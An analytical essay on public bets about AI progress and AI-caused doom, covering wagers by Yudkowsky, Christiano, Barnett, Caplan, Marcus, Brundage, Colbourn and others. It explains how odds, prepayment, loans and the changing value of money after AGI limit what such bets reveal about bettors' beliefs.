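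In June 2014, news spread that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed a Turing test. Kurzweil said that this had not won him his bet, according to Business Insider's *Ray Kurzweil Says He Didn't Actually Win The Longest-Running Bet* (2014). His chances have improved since then, and in late 2025 forecasters answering Barnett's (2020) question *By 2029 will a computer have passed the Turing test* put them at 85%.

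Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could destroy humanity, and Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, bet on whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students. They staked no money. Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, proposed that the winner gain "epistemic credit", meaning that people who listen to both men would give the winner's views more weight. Yudkowsky put the chance of gold at 16% and Christiano at 8%, so a gold would give Yudkowsky a factor of two, or one bit. Without a gold, Christiano's 92% against Yudkowsky's 84% would give Christiano a factor of only 1.1, about an eighth of a bit. When a reader objected that a factor of two was far too much, Christiano agreed that neither man had thought carefully about the question and that people could reasonably update much less.

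In July 2025 Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 points out of 42, which AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists as gold-medal standard. Readers still disagreed about whether this met the terms of Yudkowsky's bet with Christiano. One thought the July announcements did not yet meet the bet's standards but came close to a win for Yudkowsky. Another thought they qualified, because the two men had at one point discussed the capability existing by the end of 2025. In a comment on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano traced the confusion to that early conversation. He had later adopted a definition that required someone to build the AI before the contest, and had raised his own estimate from 4% to 8% after looking at real problems and medal thresholds. An outside judge would have helped, and a similar bet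 described in azsantosk's *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* (2023) had one. azsantosk and Michael Vassar asked the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz to settle any disagreement.

Both Yudkowsky and Christiano had thought a gold medal unlikely, so the result mainly shows that Christiano was further off. More usefully, Christiano had written beforehand that he expected a gold medal to raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%. Readers can check whether he changed his estimate as he predicted, and someone who was posturing would have had little reason to publish such a figure.

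### Barnett and Besiroglu's seven milestones

In April 2022 a forum post gave a better than 30% chance that AI would reach "extremely dangerous levels" within three to seven years. Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, replied with an offer to bet up to $1,000 that no more than one of these events would occur by the deadline:

- AI scores above 80% on every subject in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge;
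- a developer trains a single model with more than 10^30 operations, or on hardware that would cost $1 billion in the cloud;
- AI scores above 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator;
- AI solves over 80% of the competition-level programming problems in a benchmark called APPS;
- AI wins gold at the Mathematical Olympiad;
- a robot loads and empties a dishwasher at close to human speed, without breakages;
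- Tesla's self-driving software makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles.

Two people accepted. Tomás B. took the even-odds version for 2026, and Helm-Burger risked $1,500 to win $500 on the version for 2030.

Barnett announced at once that he thought he had a more than 50% chance of losing the 2030 bet. He had made it because the odds were good, as he needed only a 25% chance of winning to break even. If he put his chance at 40%, for example, he would expect to gain $300 on average. Making the bet therefore did not mean that he expected slow progress on those milestones.

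A few months later a new model did far better on MATH than its predecessors. Barnett downloaded the problems, found that many of them were routine, and lowered his estimate of his chance of winning to about 50% for 2026 and 25% for 2030. In a later retrospective he found that he had misjudged nearly all of the milestones. The one for computing power would have been met even if the existing trend had continued without accelerating. He still thought he had been right about the dishwasher. In a comment on Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, he said he lost because his timelines were too long and he had not thought carefully about the milestones. Barnett conceded on March 16, 2023 and Besiroglu on December 23, with more than two years left before the earlier deadline.

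Barnett was puzzled that so few people had taken the bet, since the terms had turned out to favour takers heavily. One reader estimated that dozens or even hundreds of forum members with short timelines had seen the offer, and wondered whether the low uptake "says something about actual beliefs vs talked about beliefs". Barnett thought a simpler explanation was that few people had examined the benchmarks closely enough to see how weak they were.

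The comments include other innocent reasons for declining the bets. The original post had claimed a probability of just over 30%, while the offers made sense only to someone whose probability was above 50% for 2026 or 75% for 2030. Barnett replied that the milestones fell well short of AGI and so should be much likelier, but a reader who roughly agreed with the post still did not want the bet. The 2030 version also tied up $1,500 for almost eight years to win $500, a return of about 3.8% a year even for someone certain to win. Several readers added that money might be useless to the winner. The silence of most forum members is therefore weak evidence that they were exaggerating.

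### Caplan's two bets

By January 2023, Caplan had won 24 public bets in a row, and ChatGPT had just received a D on his labour economics exam. In *AI Bet!*, he estimated that at least 95% of new technologies overpromise and underdeliver, and he accepted Barnett's challenge. Barnett paid his $500 immediately, and he will choose the AI. Caplan will grade its answers as if a student had written them, and Barnett can appeal to Alex Tabarrok, Caplan's colleague, if an exam or a grade seems unfair.

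OpenAI released GPT-4 two months later. Barnett's *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A* describes the model's success on the old exam. Caplan suspected it might have been lucky or seen the answers in training, so he gave it an exam from a new course with no past exams. His *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* reports that it got an A and the highest score in the class. "This is the real deal," he wrote. The bet remains open because its terms call for six exams, but by early 2025 traders on Manifold gave Caplan a 7% chance of winning.

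Caplan changed his mind about exams but still did not accept that AI would soon transform the economy. He expects it to resemble electricity or the internet, which took decades to have their full effect. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, suspects the effects will be dramatic but is unsure whether they will be good or bad. Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* gives the terms of their bet, which covers both possibilities. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if in any year up to 2044 world output is plausibly at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000.

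Quadrupling in 20 years takes growth of about 7.2% a year. Karnofsky believes his side would have lost the bet in every previous 20-year period in history. But he breaks even if his chance of winning is 17%, so he could accept the bet while thinking there is about an 83% chance that neither extreme will happen. His acceptance therefore reveals less about his credence than a casual reader might suppose, and it doesn't show whether he fears catastrophe or expects a boom.

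Caplan is the judge of this bet too. He has promised to count production that official statistics might miss, such as the output of factories that AI systems run in space for their own purposes. Few people would accept an opponent as judge unless they trusted him, so such bets are mainly open to people who already know each other's reputations.

### Litt and Besiroglu on mathematics papers

Besiroglu, who had bet against fast progress in 2022, was betting on it by March 2025. Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, had been mocking inflated descriptions of AI on social media, and Besiroglu proposed a bet in the discussion that followed. The bet, described in Besiroglu's (2025) *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper*, is on whether AI can produce number theory papers as good as those published in 2025 by the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal. The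 AI must work autonomously and use no more than $100,000 of computing per paper, a rough guess at what it costs for a top mathematician to write one.

Litt is judging the bet. He called it an imperfect proxy for the question he and Besiroglu were discussing, whether AI would have an absolute advantage over top mathematicians. He said he would lean towards giving Besiroglu the win in an unclear case. The AI's ability had to be repeatable, although Litt thought a single autonomous result as important as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be enough.

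Daniel Litt wrote "I now expect to lose this bet" in February 2026, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math*. On August 1, OpenAI announced that its model Astra had solved ten open problems in mathematics, and Litt conceded within days. He said in Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills* that AI had not yet met the terms but would do so very soon. The *Annals* had not accepted an AI-written paper at that point.

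Litt conceded only in part. He had assumed that a system able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them, which proved false. The models' best work in August covered only a small part of what mathematicians do, and they made up for lacking many human skills with superhuman ability in other areas. Besiroglu won under the bet's wording, but the absolute advantage the bet was meant to measure remained in dispute.

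### Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks

Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024 after six years of policy work there. Two months later he agreed to a bet based on tasks that Marcus had proposed in earlier essays. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* leaves out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, because Marcus and Brundage wanted the result to depend on AI and not on robot hardware.

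Four of the tasks closely follow the tests Marcus offered Musk in 2022, on films, novels, bug-free code and converting published proofs into a form software can check. The other six range from things an ordinary adult can do to the limit of human ability: writing short biographies and obituaries without invented facts, learning a new video game, writing legal briefs without invented cases, writing Pulitzer-calibre books, writing Oscar-calibre screenplays, and making paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries.

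Brundage risks $20,000 to win $2,000. If money were his only concern, he would accept only if he thought AI had at least a 91% chance of managing eight of the ten tasks. Marcus needs to think only that AI has at least a 9% chance of falling short. In their announcement, they advise readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds. This is correct, because the bet requires high confidence from Brundage and very little from Marcus. The 54 forecasters in Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance in January 2025. At that probability, Brundage's side of a cash bet would lose about $16,000 on average.

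The financial penalty is much smaller than this suggests, because both men have pledged to donate their sums whoever wins, and the winner chooses which charities receive the $22,000. If each man would have given his share to a favourite charity anyway, the break-even probabilities are still 91% and 9%, but an error costs only the difference in how much good the two men's charities do with the money. Suppose Brundage privately thought AI had a 50% chance. In a cash bet he would lose $9,000 on average. If he believed that a dollar to Marcus's charity did 90% as much good as a dollar to his own, his average loss in the charity bet would be equivalent to $900. The public record of his forecast probably puts more pressure on him than the money.

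Marcus wrote in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (September 2026) that the number of these tasks AI had solved "still looks to be approximately zero". That was already a harsh assessment a month after OpenAI's ten results, and it soon became harder to defend. Live Science reported that on September 8 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics, and that about 10,000 of its AI agents had found the solution in 88 hours. In October Anthropic announced that one of its models, with no human input, had found the core of an algorithm refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about how hard certain logic problems are. OpenAI refuted the same hypothesis with a machine-checked proof.

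These results bear on two of the ten tasks. A judge could reasonably consider the Navier–Stokes solution a discovery of Nobel calibre, though another might question whether mathematics counts as science or whether the result shifted a paradigm. The task on proofs requires AI to convert existing proofs into a form a computer can check, not to prove something new. After Litt and the computer scientist Ernest Davis discussed its wording, Marcus and Brundage narrowed it to papers that rely on results already in formal libraries. AI would have to convert 20 such papers, from different areas of mathematics, without a single failure. Systems that produce machine-checked proofs of major new theorems can very likely do this, but someone would still have to run the test or persuade the judges that AI could pass it.

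The judges will consider feasibility, so they may credit AI with a task that nobody has attempted if it could be done with roughly $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. Marcus's count of "solved" tasks therefore applies a stricter standard than the one he agreed to.

Brundage could win even if AI writes no prizewinning book or screenplay, but only if it succeeds at all eight of the other tasks. Several of those require near-perfect reliability. A panel might accept that AI had solved one of the great problems of mathematics and still rule for Marcus because AI invented facts in obituaries or left bugs in a long program. Marcus emphasises this weakness in his essay, so he would have been right about reliability, but few people would take his win as proof that AI had progressed slowly.

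### Benchmarks and the economy

Barnett's own forecasts show that a bet on AI progress can be settled long before the bettor expects AI to transform the world. Over about two years, his median date for AI that scores very highly on college exams moved from around 2030 to 2025, and his median for AI that radically transforms the human condition moved from about 2070 to 2047. A reader told him that losing the bet should make him accept dates between 2025 and 2029. He disagreed because regulation, war and other problems could delay the transformation even after impressive software existed. Before conceding the bet, he had already written in *Updating my AI timelines* (Barnett, 2022) that he expected AI to become general and dangerous well before it could push world economic growth above 30% a year.

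He and Besiroglu had chosen benchmarks because people with very different views of how AI would affect the economy could agree on them. They lost the bet because of that choice, since by 2025 AI had passed the benchmark and mathematics milestones but not the ones for the dishwasher and the self-driving car. Sceptics who bet on economic measures have done better so far. In September 2026 Marcus wrote that AI had "scarcely budged" the global economy, citing weak productivity estimates from the San Francisco Federal Reserve. Two sceptics who held identical opinions in 2022 might now have opposite results because one bet on MATH and lost, while the other bet on growth and is comfortably ahead.

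Bets on economic outcomes are hard to interpret because things other than AI move the economy, as deBoer found when he drafted his conditions. *I bet superforecaster David Manheim 2 k$* (Grilo, 2025) describes a bet on US unemployment that began as a test of short AI timelines. Manheim, who has an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments, explained that he was partly expecting faster AI and partly worried about US economic policy and a recession. He could win because of a recession unrelated to AI, or lose even if AGI arrived, if companies kept their staff or displaced workers found other jobs. Thomas Kwa, a commenter who leaned towards Grilo's side, argued that 8% unemployment would require AI to replace workers faster than an AI-driven boom could re-employ them.

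The extreme threshold in Karnofsky's bet keeps small disturbances from deciding it, but Caplan could win even if his prediction that AI would do nothing dramatic soon looked badly wrong. For example, he would win $1,000 if the world economy in 2044 were 3.9 times its 2024 size, which would require growth of 7% a year for two decades.

*Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* (Remmelt and Abramovitch, 2025) describes a rare bet in which both sides published their probabilities. Remmelt stood to win $25,000 or lose $5,000, so he broke even at 17%. He put his chance of winning at about 25% and Abramovitch put it at about 4%, so both had good reason to accept. Remmelt would win if at least two of three figures collapsed by the end of 2026: OpenAI's annual revenue, Anthropic's annual revenue and Nvidia's quarterly data-centre revenue. He thought a crash would most plausibly hit investment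 and leave subscription revenue mostly intact, so the crash he considered most likely might not have won him the bet. He had proposed measures of investment, but the final terms were a compromise.

Less than two weeks after the announcement, Remmelt lowered his estimate to about one in eight. At that probability he would lose $1,250 on average, but he honoured the bet. Anyone who inferred from the bet that summer that he still put the probability above 17% would have been wrong. With less than a month left, no such crash has happened, and he is almost certain to lose.

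### Early concessions

Litt and Barnett each gave up any remaining chance of winning by conceding early, but neither sacrificed much money. Litt's chance was worth $1,000 multiplied by its probability, because he would have gained $250 instead of paying $750. If he thought he had a 10% chance of winning in 2030, conceding cost him $100, plus the use of $750 for three and a half years. Barnett thought that if he won, it would probably be on a technicality.

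Litt and Barnett's concessions are better evidence because of who made them. Litt was known as a critic of AI hype, and he was also the judge. If his scepticism had been a performance, he could have waited and ruled against borderline papers for years. He conceded before he had to, so his new opinion was very likely sincere. The concessions don't show whether he and Barnett had believed their original forecasts, since someone who was posturing might also drop a position once it became embarrassing.

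On that question, Barnett's dated estimates are more persuasive than his concession. He published his doubts about the 2030 bet when he made it, and he publicly lowered his figures as evidence came in, long before the outcome was clear. Later bets fit too, as Barnett bet on AI against Caplan in January 2023 and Besiroglu did so against Litt in 2025. People who had only been pretending to be sceptical would have had less reason to bet on the opposite view, though Besiroglu by then had an interest in optimism as a co-founder of Mechanize, which builds training environments for AI.

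Conceding can also win admiration, so a calculating person might concede early in a community that respects graceful losers. When Barnett worried that losing would destroy his credibility, a reader reassured him that making the bet had been "virtuous". A slower concession doesn't suggest bad faith either. Besiroglu conceded the same bet nine months after Barnett, who had made clear that he wasn't asking him to hurry.

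### Who bets, and which bets finish first

The side expecting faster progress won every bet in the table that has ended, partly because AI did move quickly. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, AI experts and the general public had expected too little, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic.

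But the form of the bets also favours this result. Someone who bets that AI will reach a milestone by 2030 can win in any year before then, while the opponent usually has to wait for the deadline. Optimists will therefore tend to win the first bets to finish, even if sceptics eventually win half of all the bets. Early concessions come from sceptics for the same reason. By contrast, AI Forecast Ledger, which tracks the most prominent public claims, had settled five by September 2026 and marked four as misses, including Elon Musk's forecast of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

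The bettors are also unusual people. Many belong to online communities that treat betting as a virtue, and several know each other. Their motives often have little to do with profit. Helm-Burger wrote that his goal was "to convince people that I take my beliefs seriously", and that the sum would hardly affect his life. Manheim considered his bet close to fair and made it mainly to put his pessimism on record. He said it was also a hedge, because the money would be worth more to him if he was right. Remmelt planned to spend any winnings on organising opposition to weakened AI companies. Abramovitch, an experienced trader, wanted to make money, and remarked that small bets allow "cheap signaling".

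Readers of the Grilo–Manheim bet complained about such motives. One wanted people to bet only when they expected a substantial profit, because a bet at nearly neutral odds shows little conviction. Kwa thought odds of 3 to 1 would have better indicated the midpoint between the two men's views. He also observed that a few hundred dollars was enough to start a good discussion on the forum, which explains why so many of the stakes are small.

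Critics seriously suspect almost nobody in the record of posturing. The chief executives of the large AI companies, who attract that suspicion most, are not in it. The record can show that sincere people sometimes accept bets they expect to lose, keep bets they no longer like, and concede before they must. It can't show how often a posturer would accept a bet, because it includes no confirmed posturer. Barnett and Besiroglu's offer, the only one with a visible audience, doesn't fill that gap. It drew two takers, but nobody measured how large the audience was or what its members privately believed.

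## Betting when the outcome could make money worthless

A person who bets on AGI and wins collects the money in a world that AGI has already changed. If everyone is dead, the winnings are useless, and if machines have made everyone rich, the winnings may hardly matter. A dollar may therefore be worth more to someone in one outcome than in another, and any bet on AGI depends on this state-dependent value of money. The translator and the shareholder who considered the $35 contract were mild cases, because an intelligence explosion only made one of them poorer and the other richer. When the value of money changes more than that, a person's bets can be consistent with almost any belief about AGI.

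### What AGI could do to a dollar

Extinction is the simplest case. Someone who is 99% sure that AI will kill everyone by 2030 gains nothing from a ticket that pays a million dollars if it does, so they have no reason to buy it at any price.

In the second case, AGI goes well and produces such abundance that extra money buys little that people still want. Adjusting a bet for inflation doesn't solve this, because it preserves only the purchasing power of the winnings, which matters less to someone who already has nearly everything.

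In the third case, money becomes more valuable. If AI does most of the work, wages could collapse while the owners of capital prosper, and each dollar would matter more to people who had lived on a salary. Money might also buy far more than it does today, since it could pay for machines that do the work of whole laboratories.

One formula covers all three. Suppose a forecaster wins W dollars if AGI arrives by a certain date and loses L dollars if it does not. Let p be her credence, and let v be the value to her of a dollar after AGI divided by the value of a dollar without it. For stakes that are small compared with her wealth, the bet is worth taking when

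p × v × W > (1 − p) × L.

She then bets like someone who values all dollars equally and has a credence of

b = pv / (pv + 1 − p).

If her credence in AGI is 50% and a dollar after AGI is worth a tenth as much to her as a dollar otherwise (v = 0.1), then b is 0.05 / 0.55, or about 9%. She would pay at most about $9 for a ticket that pays $100 if AGI arrives. An observer who ignored v would infer a credence of 9% and conclude that she was exaggerating her forecast more than fivefold.

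| Credence | Bets like this if money becomes worthless (v = 0) | If a dollar is worth a tenth as much (v = 0.1) | If it keeps its value (v = 1) | If it is worth five times as much (v = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 1% | 10% | 36% |
| 50% | 0% | 9% | 50% | 83% |
| 90% | 0% | 47% | 90% | 98% |

AGI could lead to any of the three outcomes, so v is an average over them. Suppose a forecaster thinks that AGI, if it arrives, has a 30% chance of killing everyone, a 50% chance of making a dollar worth a tenth as much to her, and a 20% chance of making it worth five times as much. Then v is 0 + 0.05 + 1, or 1.05. She should bet almost as if money kept its value, even though she thinks it will probably lose most or all of that value. People who decline to bet because money will "probably" be worthless after AGI leave out the case where it becomes more valuable, which contributes most to the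 average.

A low v doesn't rule out a bet if both sides agree on v. Kokotajlo's credence in an intelligence explosion was 50% and Erdil's was 20%. If both valued a dollar after the explosion at a tenth of a dollar now, Kokotajlo would pay up to $9 for the $100 contract and Erdil would sell it for anything above $2.40, so a price of $5 would suit them both. But disagreement about v can prevent a bet. If Erdil expected money to keep its value, he would want at least $20, while Kokotajlo would still pay no more than $9. No price would suit them both, even though they sincerely disagreed by 30 percentage points.

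### Separating belief from the value of money

Economists and statisticians worked on this problem long before anyone applied it to AI. Ramsey and de Finetti inferred a person's probabilities from choices, and the statistician Leonard Savage later gave the method its standard form. Karni (1996), in *Probabilities and Beliefs*, argued that the method depends on a tacit convention that a prize has the same value in every outcome. The axioms of rational choice do not imply this convention. If the prize's value does vary with the outcome, the probabilities inferred from someone's bets can be consistent and still differ from the person's beliefs.

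The statisticians Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane illustrated the difficulty in 1990 with bets in two currencies whose exchange rate depends on the outcome. A person who prices the bets in dollars and then in yen will seem to hold two different sets of probabilities, and the bets alone do not show which set the person believes. Similarly, suppose AGI would make land ten times as expensive in dollars, but an acre would be equally useful to a forecaster with or without AGI. If she thinks AGI has a 50% chance of arriving, she will bet dollars as if the chance were 9% and acres as if it were 50%.

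Recovering the forecaster's belief requires extra information about what she values. *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities* (Schmeidler, Karni and Vind, 1983) derives probabilities and values together by requiring a person's actual choices to be consistent with those they would make under a hypothetical set of probabilities. One could ask the forecaster what she would pay for the $100 ticket if a fair coin decided whether AGI arrived. An answer of $9 would mean that v is about 0.1, and her credence could then be calculated from her real bets. But nobody can run that lottery, so she stakes nothing on her answer, and a posturer could claim a low v as an excuse for refusing bets.

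In *Elicitation of Subjective Probabilities When Preferences Are State-Dependent*, Karni (1999) later designed an experiment for eliciting probabilities from people who maximise expected utility but value money differently depending on the outcome. A laboratory can do this for many events, but not for extinction, because no experimenter can pay anyone afterwards.

### Paying the believer first

The usual solution is to pay the believer before the event. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a version in 2007 that used gold. Someone who expected gold to become worthless in 2030 would pay an ounce a year from 2010 to 2020 to someone who expected it to become worthless in 2020. If gold still had value in 2020, the payments would reverse, at two ounces a year. Robin Hanson objected, and Yudkowsky conceded, that such contracts would only reproduce interest rates, which reflect both people's wish to have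 things sooner and their beliefs about whether they will have to repay.

Ten years later he made a simpler bet of the same kind with Caplan. A prepaid bet is one in which the sceptic pays at once and the believer repays the money with a premium if the predicted event does not happen. It has four steps:

1. The sceptic gives the believer a sum of money.
2. The believer spends it, or gives it to a cause, while it is still useful.
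3. If the world ends, nobody repays anything.
4. If it survives until the deadline, the believer repays the larger sum that they agreed.

The believer gains from what he does with the money before the outcome is known. One reader of a later bet overlooked this when calling it a "sure-loss situation" for the believer, who has to pay if he is wrong and is dead if he is right.

In January 2017 Caplan sent Yudkowsky $100. Under the terms Caplan published, Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control has not ended the world before January 1, 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still "running around on the surface of the Earth". He also wins if someone deliberately destroys the world using an AI they control. The debt passes to Yudkowsky's main heir if that heir inherits more than $200 from him. The terms also rule out the argument that everyone is living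 in a simulation, or that an AI is deceiving people into thinking they survived.

Vasco Grilo and Greg Colbourn copied the design in 2024 with far more money. In *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, Grilo (2024) describes sending €10,000 to PauseAI, which Colbourn supports and which campaigns against the development of more powerful AI. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they must pay €20,000, adjusted for US inflation, in January 2028. Grilo planned to donate the proceeds to animal charities, which he had come to think did more good than work on AI risk.

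The third bet used the same terms as Yudkowsky's. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) reports that he paid Colbourn $250 and will get back $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world has not ended by January 1, 2030.

To find the believer's implied probability, suppose that, apart from the risk of doom, he considers a dollar today as good as a dollar invested until the deadline at a real return of r (a return after inflation). He receives X now and repays R after T years with probability 1 − d, where d is his credence in doom. He breaks even when

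(1 − d) × R = X × (1 + r)^T.

At 5% a year, Yudkowsky's $100 would grow to $188 over almost 13 years. He breaks even if his expected repayment, (1 − d) × $200, is also $188, which makes d, the probability of doom, 6%. Colbourn's €10,000 would grow to about €11,960 in 3.67 years, so he breaks even if the probability of doom is 40%.

| Bet | Sum paid first | Sum owed if humans survive | Length | Equivalent real interest rate | Believer breaks even at this chance of doom |
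|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan and Yudkowsky, 2017 | $100 | $200 | Almost 13 years | 5.5% | 6% |
| Grilo and Colbourn, 2024 | €10,000 | €20,000 | 3.67 years | 21% | 40% |
| Caplan and Colbourn, 2026 | $250 | $500 | Under 4 years | At least 19% | At least 39% |

These are lower limits for the believers and upper limits for the sceptics. Accepting the bet would show only that Yudkowsky put the chance of doom by 2030 above 6% and that Caplan put it below that. Yudkowsky could accept the bet while thinking that humanity will very probably survive until then. Both men had already made much stronger claims in public.

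Colbourn's first bet is closer to what he claimed. He had said that AGI was 0–5 years away and had about a 90% chance of causing doom. In the discussion below *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, he put humanity's chance of surviving the next five years at about 50%, and Grilo noted that Colbourn's median date for extinction fell a little after January 2028. If that meant a 48% chance of extinction by the deadline, Colbourn's expected repayment was 52% of €20,000, or €10,400. This is about €1,560 less than the €11,960 he could have had by investing the original sum. The bet was mildly favourable on his stated numbers, but would have been bad for someone who privately thought doom had a 10% chance.

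These percentages depend on the assumed return, and for the 2017 bet they hardly depend on anything else.

| Real return | Break-even chance of doom, 2017 bet | Break-even chance of doom, 2024 bet |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 1% | 43% | 48% |
| 3% | 27% | 44% |
| 5% | 6% | 40% |
| 10% | None: worth taking at any credence | 29% |

Caplan described his own bet with Yudkowsky as "primarily a bet that annualized real interest rates stay below 5.5%", because above that rate he could double his money without the bet. Someone who would otherwise have borrowed at a real rate of 10% could have taken Yudkowsky's side even if they thought AI posed no danger.

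Yudkowsky also said in the comments that the bet did not necessarily represent a strong view. In 2016 he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars, one against the Go program AlphaGo and one against Donald Trump's election, while Caplan kept winning, so he jokingly proposed using Caplan's luck to save the world. He added that getting the world to 2030 had seemed like the most he could reasonably ask for, which is probably better evidence of his expectations than the $100.

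Paying first solves the problem of extinction, but the value of the repayment still depends on what a dollar is worth to a survivor. Suppose a forecaster sees no risk of extinction but gives a 50% chance to an abundance in which a dollar matters a tenth as much. She values the repayment at 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1, or 55% of its face value. Colbourn's terms would appeal to her, because at a 5% return they are worth accepting whenever that figure is below 60%. An observer could easily mistake this optimist for someone who expects doom. The opposite error is possible with someone who gives doom a 50% chance but also sees a 30% chance of surviving into a world where a dollar is worth five times as much to her. Her figure is 0.3 × 5 + 0.2 × 1, or 170%, so she would refuse the same terms despite her sincere belief that extinction is as likely as not.

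Another of Yudkowsky's bets is about whether superintelligence would be dangerous rather than when it will arrive. A commenter called entirelyuseless wrote that he had paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008 in return for a promise of $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone creates an unaligned superintelligence and the world survives. Yudkowsky owes nothing until superintelligence arrives, however late that is. Ignoring interest, he expects to break even if he thinks there is a 1% chance of having to pay.

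### The comparison with a loan

In a comment on Caplan's post, Scott Sumner asked whether the bet was anything more than a loan, since the end of the world would free him from his mortgage too. An ordinary loan therefore gives the believer everything a prepaid bet does. Kokotajlo had used the same argument in 2020 to explain why he couldn't find a good way to bet on short timelines. Money would be useless to him after what he called the point of no return, and a low-interest loan would be a cheaper way to get money before then than a bet.

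The point damages the whole method, because the believer's credence doesn't affect whether the bet or a bank loan is better for him. A €10,000 loan at 10% a year grows to a debt of about €14,200 over the length of Grilo and Colbourn's bet. The loan and the bet both give him the same €10,000 to spend first. If the world ends, he repays neither. If it survives, the loan saves him €5,800, or more once inflation raises the sum he owes under the bet. Anyone who can borrow at that rate should turn down the bet, whether he puts the chance of doom at 1% or 99%. Raising the premium to test him harder would only make the loan more attractive.

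Zach Stein-Perlman, a reader of Grilo's post, told Colbourn that the bet was therefore a bad one given Colbourn's own beliefs. He said Colbourn could have borrowed €10,000 instead and repaid about €15,000 after four years. Colbourn replied that he could not get a bank loan because he had no stable income. He could borrow against his cryptocurrency at about 10%, but the rate might rise above 15%, and he might lose the collateral. He also wanted the bet to show how seriously he took the danger.

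Grilo thought believers should borrow from banks until the next loan would cost as much as the bet, and then use both. If he is right, a prepaid bet mainly suits people whom banks turn away or who have already borrowed heavily. A believer with a good salary and a cheap line of credit would have no reason to accept, and his refusal would not be evidence against his forecast.

Some believers may have ethical doubts about borrowing from a bank. In 2007 Yudkowsky said he would be uncomfortable taking out a loan that he believed would fall due after the singularity, his term for the upheaval superintelligence would bring, unless the lender understood this too. A commenter answered that a borrower with an unusual opinion had no duty to disclose it, just as a bank that expected prices to fall would not warn customers before selling them a fixed-rate mortgage. For someone who shares Yudkowsky's concern,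 a prepaid bet is better than a loan because the sceptic knows exactly why the believer wants the money.

Yudkowsky raised a separate objection when Colbourn was looking for takers. A believer who sets money aside to be sure he can repay his debt can't spend it before the end, so he gains nothing from the bet. Suppose he has €20,000 in savings, earning 5% a year, and wants to give €10,000 to a campaign.

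| | Uses his own €10,000 | Takes the bet and sets aside €20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Given to the campaign now | €10,000 | €10,000 |
| Left in January 2028 if humanity survives | About €12,000 | About €3,900 |

The campaign gets the same amount in both columns, and the bet costs him about €8,000 if he survives. If doom comes, he has kept €20,000 out of use until the end instead of €10,000. The bet leaves him worse off either way, so his credence again makes no difference.

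Colbourn replied that he intended to keep about half his wealth for use after the next five years anyway, because he thought he had about an even chance of living that long. This does not answer the objection, since he could have given PauseAI €10,000 out of that half. He also said that a given sum for PauseAI in 2024 was worth far more to him than twice that sum in 2028. This is a reason to give early, but it does not justify giving somebody else's money at 21% interest.

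His reply about investments is better. He owned shares in start-ups and some cryptocurrency, and he expected them to more than double by the deadline if humanity survived. Taking Grilo's money meant he could keep €10,000 of these investments instead of selling them. If they tripled, he would have €30,000, repay €20,000 and be left with a €10,000 profit. But Stein-Perlman had already pointed out that someone who accepts for this reason is betting on high returns to capital and "not really on doom". Colbourn's acceptance is good evidence that he was optimistic about his investments, found it hard to borrow, or valued the publicity, but weaker evidence that he put the probability of doom above 40%.

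### Default, collateral and the law

Yudkowsky's objection no longer applies if the believer spends everything and counts on earning the money to repay the sceptic later. The sceptic then has to worry about whether he will be repaid. The more securely the believer guarantees repayment, the less he gains from the bet.

Sincere belief makes the problem worse, because someone who is nearly certain that the world will end before the deadline has little reason to save for repayment. A commenter on *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* argued that such a person might even be right to spend the repayment money on preventing doom and accept a ruined reputation if the world survived. The commenter was therefore reluctant to bet with believers. Colbourn said that only an "immoral sociopath" would plan to default, and that sacrificing the common good for short-term gain had created the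 danger from AI in the first place.

Grilo thought this risk was far larger than the risk of extinction, which the bet was supposed to be about. He needed to recover 60% of the €20,000 on average to match investing the money at 5%, and he expected to recover about 90%. He put the annual risk of human extinction at one in ten million, or less than one in two million over the whole bet. Virtually all of the 10% he subtracted was therefore for the chance that Colbourn would not pay in full, and he would have made the same decision if he had thought extinction a thousand times as likely.

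Before he found Grilo, Colbourn spent about a year on the social network X offering to borrow sums of up to $250,000 and repay double after five years. That is a return of about 15% a year, but he found only one taker, for about $30. The sceptics who ignored his offer are much more likely to have missed it, or to have been unwilling to lend money to a stranger, than to have secretly feared extinction. Critics who call believers insincere for ignoring a challenge to bet overlook similar explanations.

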